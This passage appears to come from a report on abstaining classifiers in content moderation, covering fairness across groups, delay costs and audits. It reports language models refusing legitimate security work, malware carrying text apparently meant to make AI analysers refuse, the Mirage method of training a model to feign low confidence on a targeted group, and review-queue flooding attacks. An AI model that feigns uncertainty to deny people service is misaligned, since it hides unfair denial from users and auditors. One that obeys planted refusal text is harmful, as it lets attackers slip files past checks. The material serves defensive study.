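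Jones and colleagues explain this with the margin, defined here as the classifier's confidence when its prediction is right and the negative of that confidence when its prediction is wrong. Abstention removes the cases with margins near zero. Suppose the margins in three groups follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, and the classifier abstains whenever the margin is between −1 and 1.

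| Average margin | Accuracy on all cases | Accuracy on verdicts given |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.1% | 95.6% |
| 0.25 | 59.9% | 68.2% |
| −0.25 | 40.1% | 31.8% |

The first two groups improve, but the gap between them grows from 24 to 27 points. The third group gets worse because most of its confident predictions are wrong. Jones and colleagues proved that, for symmetric distributions like these, abstention helps a group that starts above 50% accuracy and hurts one that starts below it.

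One remedy is group DRO, a training method that concentrates on the group where the model currently does worst. It made accuracy more equal across groups before abstention, and abstention then improved accuracy for every group. It requires group labels in the training data, which a moderation team may not have.

A later test of the same remedy on toxic comments got a very different result. Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, trained a small language model on news comments. With ordinary training, withholding the least confident 30% of verdicts cut the overall error rate from 5.35% to 0.75%. With group DRO, the error rate rose as the model abstained more. Surana blames poor calibration, but a poorly calibrated model can still rank its verdicts correctly from most to least reliable. Another possible cause is that comments mentioning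 no identity still carried 83% of the training weight, so the method may have focused very little on the groups it was meant to help.

Even with ordinary training, the benefit of abstaining was uneven. The error rate on comments about white people started about 20 percentage points above the rate on comments that mentioned no identity, and was still 11 points above it at 70% coverage. Although the gap narrowed, the ratio of the two error rates rose from about five to one to at least sixteen to one. The remaining errors included confident false alarms on anti-racist comments and on the sentence "His skin is white like the Clintons." The test had only 276 comments about white people, so the exact figures are uncertain. For comments about women or men, the gap nearly vanished.

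### Identity terms, dialect and language

*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati et al., 2025) sent five million queries to five commercial moderation services and found that they, too, often used identity terms such as "black" to predict hate speech. The services flagged too many reclaimed slurs and posts that argued against hate, and missed hate expressed in coded language. Dialect has a similar effect. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) found that a widely used toxicity model scored African American English 1.8 times as toxic, on average, as Standard American English.

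A group can also get too little protection. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, gave four language models hateful sentences in which only the target changed. Two of the models missed hate against women more often (by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points) than the same hate against other groups. One of them treated "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike, but called the same sentence about trans people hate speech. Adding a definition of hate speech that listed sex as a protected characteristic did not close the gap.

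The models' average confidence in their errors did not differ systematically between groups. A confidence threshold would therefore probably withhold a similar share of each group's errors, still leaving women with more misses than the other groups. This is a milder problem than the one Jones and colleagues describe, where the worst-served group has the most confident errors, but abstention doesn't solve it either.

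For some languages, the classifier's score contains almost no information about which posts are harmful. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard on hateful statements without slurs or swearing. It missed 9% of them in English, 63% in Arabic and 77% in Hindi written in Latin letters. Its score ranked a hateful statement above a harmless one that resembled hate 84% of the time in English, 59% in Arabic and 54% in Hindi. Guessing would give 50%. Individual native speakers labelling the same Hindi cases had a balanced accuracy of 92%.

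This comparison suggests choosing which cases to send to native speakers by the language of the text, since the guard's confidence can't be used to identify the doubtful ones. The guard was built to screen requests to chatbots, not to detect hate speech. The researchers' company also sells competing technology.

Training data can also make a classifier confidently wrong about text in an entire writing system. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes an early guard whose developers had translated only the harmful examples into other languages. The guard learned to treat non-Latin writing as a sign of harm and flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with almost complete confidence. The developers fixed this by balancing harmful and harmless examples in each language.

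### Withholding unfair predictions

An operator can look for unfair verdicts directly instead of relying on low confidence to reveal them. Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers*, built a system called IFAC that does this in three steps:

1. It searches the classifier's past predictions for rules that treat groups differently. For example, the classifier might predict a low income for 90% of Black people with a master's degree but for only 40% of others with the same degree.
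2. If a new case matches such a rule, IFAC finds the ten most similar people in a reference group, such as white men, and the ten most similar people outside it. The prediction counts as unfair if the shares with a good outcome differ by more than 30 percentage points.
3. It combines this result with the classifier's confidence, using separate thresholds for fair and unfair predictions.

| Prediction | High confidence | Low confidence |
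|---|---|---|
| Fair | Keep it | Abstain |
| Unfair | Abstain | Reverse it |

When the classifier abstains because a prediction seems unfair, a reviewer sees the rule and the similar people behind that decision. In one example, the classifier predicted low incomes for two Black women in management, although most of the similar white men had high incomes. Many of the men compared with the first woman had more education and worked longer hours, so a reviewer could accept her prediction. The men compared with the second woman matched her in education and hours, which gave the reviewer a reason to overrule her prediction.

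Lenders and colleagues tested IFAC on census data, to predict income, and on Wisconsin court records, to predict who would not reoffend. They aimed to have the classifier decide 80% of cases and abstain on the rest. On the income data, a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) was right 78% of the time without abstention, 83% with an ordinary confidence threshold and 80% with IFAC. The ordinary threshold made the classifier miss fewer high incomes among white men but more among the other groups. The largest difference in miss rates between groups was 40 percentage points with the ordinary threshold and 20 with IFAC. On the court records, both methods raised accuracy from 62% to 65%, and IFAC reduced the differences between groups less than it had on the income data.

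One drawback of IFAC is that it lost three points of accuracy on income. Some of the predictions it withholds are probably correct descriptions of an unequal labour market. Reversing a prediction without human review is harder to justify than withholding it, because it changes the decision for someone whose case the system has just classed as doubtful. The study didn't test whether human reviewers would reach fairer decisions with the explanations.

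IFAC works on tables of facts about people, so it wouldn't transfer directly to posts. A moderation system could use a simpler check based on Wang and Song's sentences, replacing "women" with the name of another group and withholding the verdict if it changes. This would catch some confident errors that a threshold misses, but many real posts make no sense after such a swap.

### Delay as a harm in itself

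A held item burdens its owner even if a reviewer later clears it. A company may miss payday, for example, because its payroll program is in quarantine. Selective risk does not measure this harm. The operator's accounts also omit it, because the operator pays the reviewers but does not compensate the owners.

Chow's rule can include the delay. If the system holds an undecided item until a perfect reviewer sees it, and $D$ is again the cost of delaying a harmless one, abstaining costs

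$$R + (1-p)D.$$

With the earlier illustrative values, the abstention band ran from 0.02 to 0.80. If a delay counts as a loss of 3, compared with 10 for a false alarm, the band narrows to about 0.05 to 0.71. If a delay harms the owner as much as a permanent block, holding the item is never better than blocking it, because someone still has to pay for the review.

A single confidence threshold can make some users wait longer than others, even when the verdicts are accurate. In *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had three commercial AI services identify what users wanted from a digital assistant. They sent each service 1,000 requests in 51 languages and passed any answer with less than 90% confidence to a person. OpenAI's gpt-6-luna handled 59% of the English requests automatically, but only 36% of those in Swahili and 27% of those in Javanese. If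 a review took ten hours, the average delay per request would be 4.1 hours in English and 7.3 hours in Javanese.

Many of these delays were unnecessary. Gpt-6-luna had the right answer but too little confidence to give it for 22% of all English requests and 32% of Swahili ones. Separate thresholds for each language, set to allow 5% errors, still left English coverage 17 to 19 points above the average of the other languages. Translating requests into English first worked better. Among requests answered correctly in both languages, translation reduced English's advantage at the 90% threshold from 9–12 points to about 1. Translation is riskier for moderation because it can lose the slang or tone that makes a post harmful.

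When a model's confidence is a poor guide to which answers are correct, an operator who insists on equal accuracy across languages has to let the model answer very few questions. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) tested seven language models on school and university exam questions in English and 16 African languages. A correct answer had higher confidence than a wrong one 82% of the time in English and 60% in the African languages. To match the English error rate, an operator could let a model answer only 7.6% of the African-language questions. Part of the difference reflects difficulty, since confidence was also a poor guide on the hardest English questions. The study used exam questions, but an operator using one threshold for posts in many languages should check for the same pattern.

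### Abstention as a cover for denial

An operator can also cause these delays on purpose to turn some people away. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi et al., 2025) gives the example of a lender that labels unwanted applicants "uncertain" and sends them through a long review with burdensome demands. Many applicants give up, so regulators see few rejections and the lender appears cautious. A platform could similarly hold its critics' posts until the news has passed.

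The researchers showed that a company can train a model to behave this way without making it less accurate. Their method, Mirage, lowers the model's confidence on a chosen group while keeping the correct answer slightly more probable than the others. On a set of loan records, they targeted people under 35 with credit scores below 600 who wanted to borrow for home improvements. They set the model's target confidence for this group at 60%, although it was right about 94% of the time. Overall accuracy stayed at 92%, so checking accuracy would not have revealed the problem.

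Confidential Guardian detects the manipulation by having an auditor measure the mismatch between confidence and accuracy on a reference set of labelled cases. The company first commits to a model, so that it can't substitute another one during the audit. It then runs the model on the reference cases and uses a cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof to show that it computed the confidence scores correctly. The audit groups the cases by confidence, and the model passes if confidence and accuracy are close enough in every group. The auditor learns whether the model passed but nothing about its internal workings.

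On the loan data, Mirage raised the average calibration error only from 0.9 to 2.9 percentage points, but the error at the targeted confidence level was 11.4 points, so it matters to check each level separately. The proof took 0.42 seconds per case for this small model and an estimated 333 seconds for an image model that predicted people's ages. At those rates, an audit of 1,000 cases would take seven minutes for the small model and almost four days for the image model.

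The audit can miss the manipulation if the reference set contains too few people from the targeted group. It also can't distinguish deliberate manipulation from ordinary poor calibration, so Rabanser and colleagues treat a failed audit as a reason to investigate.

More fundamentally, the proof covers the model's confidence, not what the company does with it. A lender with a perfectly calibrated model could still use a stricter threshold for some applicants or delay reviewing their files. Calibration can also look equal across groups that bear unequal burdens. Yao and colleagues found no detectable difference in gpt-6-luna's calibration error between English and any other language, despite the large differences in coverage. A regulator would therefore also need each group's abstention rate, time to a final decision, and share of people who gave up waiting.

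### Refusals and failed analyses

Outsiders can also try to prevent a verdict. In September 2026, WeLiveSecurity's *GuardBreaker* reported that researchers at the security company ESET had found malware containing text apparently meant to make AI analysers refuse. It did not show that any product was affected.

Whether or not that attempt worked, the system should treat a refusal, timeout or unreadable answer as undetermined, escalate the file and hold it in the meantime. It should never record the file as clean, because then anyone who can stop the analysis could also get the file approved.

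Treating every refusal as proof of malware would be a mistake too, because language models also refuse legitimate security work. The next analyser should be one unlikely to fail in the same way, such as a sandbox or a human analyst. Asking the same model again may only produce another refusal.

### Hostile traffic and the review budget

This rule blocks one attack but allows another, because every forced escalation uses up some of the review budget. Rabanser and colleagues cite earlier work by Lorenz and others showing that attackers can trigger an abstaining classifier's fallback so often that the classifier becomes slow or expensive to run. The attacker has an advantage because software can produce doubtful items almost for free, while a person needs minutes to judge each one.

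Suppose a classifier abstains on 200 posts on a normal day, 20 of them harmful, and moderators can review 300. An attacker then adds 1,800 harmless posts that the classifier also abstains on. If moderators pick posts at random, they review 15% of the queue and find about three of the harmful posts. The other 17 go online if the system publishes posts before review. If it holds them instead, about 153 harmless posts by ordinary users are held too, and the backlog grows by 1,700 posts each day the attack continues.

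| Defence | Harmful posts reviewed, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| None | 3 |
| At most five reviews per account, attack from 10 accounts | 20 |
| The same cap, attack from 1,800 accounts | 3 |
| One review for each set of near-identical posts, attack uses 20 texts | 20 |
| Established accounts first, 15 of the harmful posts come from them | About 15 |

A cap per account works against a few busy accounts if ordinary users stay below it. It fails when the attacker can open many accounts, and it can penalize a newsroom or software publisher that legitimately sends a lot. The system also needs a safe rule for posts above the cap. If it lets them through, an attacker can exceed the cap on purpose and then send the harmful post.

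A cap on total abstentions is worse. Like a fixed coverage target, it makes the classifier guess on any doubtful posts beyond the limit, including those from ordinary users. The attacker therefore controls how much of the review budget is left for those users.

Grouping similar posts takes few resources and is often effective, but one wrong decision then applies to the whole group, and an attacker can vary the text to avoid being grouped. Giving established accounts priority protects part of the review budget from attackers. However, it disadvantages new users, who wait longest, and people who already have more of their posts sent to review because of their language or dialect. If the queue is ordered by expected harm, an attacker can make harmless posts look serious. Reserving some reviews for a random sample keeps these posts from taking up the whole budget.

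Monitoring the abstention rate can reveal an attack early. If 10,000 posts normally arrive each day and the classifier abstains on 2% of them, chance alone would rarely push the count above about 242, so a jump to 2,000 would be obvious. Real traffic varies more than this calculation assumes, and a big news story or a change in the software under review can also raise the count. An alarm should therefore prompt someone to look at the cases. It shouldn't automatically loosen the threshold, because an attacker could then trigger the alarm with some posts to get others through.

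The total number of abstentions can also hide an attack on a small group. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 posts are in one minority language, and abstentions on them rise from 2 to 30. The total rises only from 200 to 228, which triggers no alert, but 30% of the group's posts are now waiting for review. Separate counts by language, source and reason for abstention would show the change on the first day.
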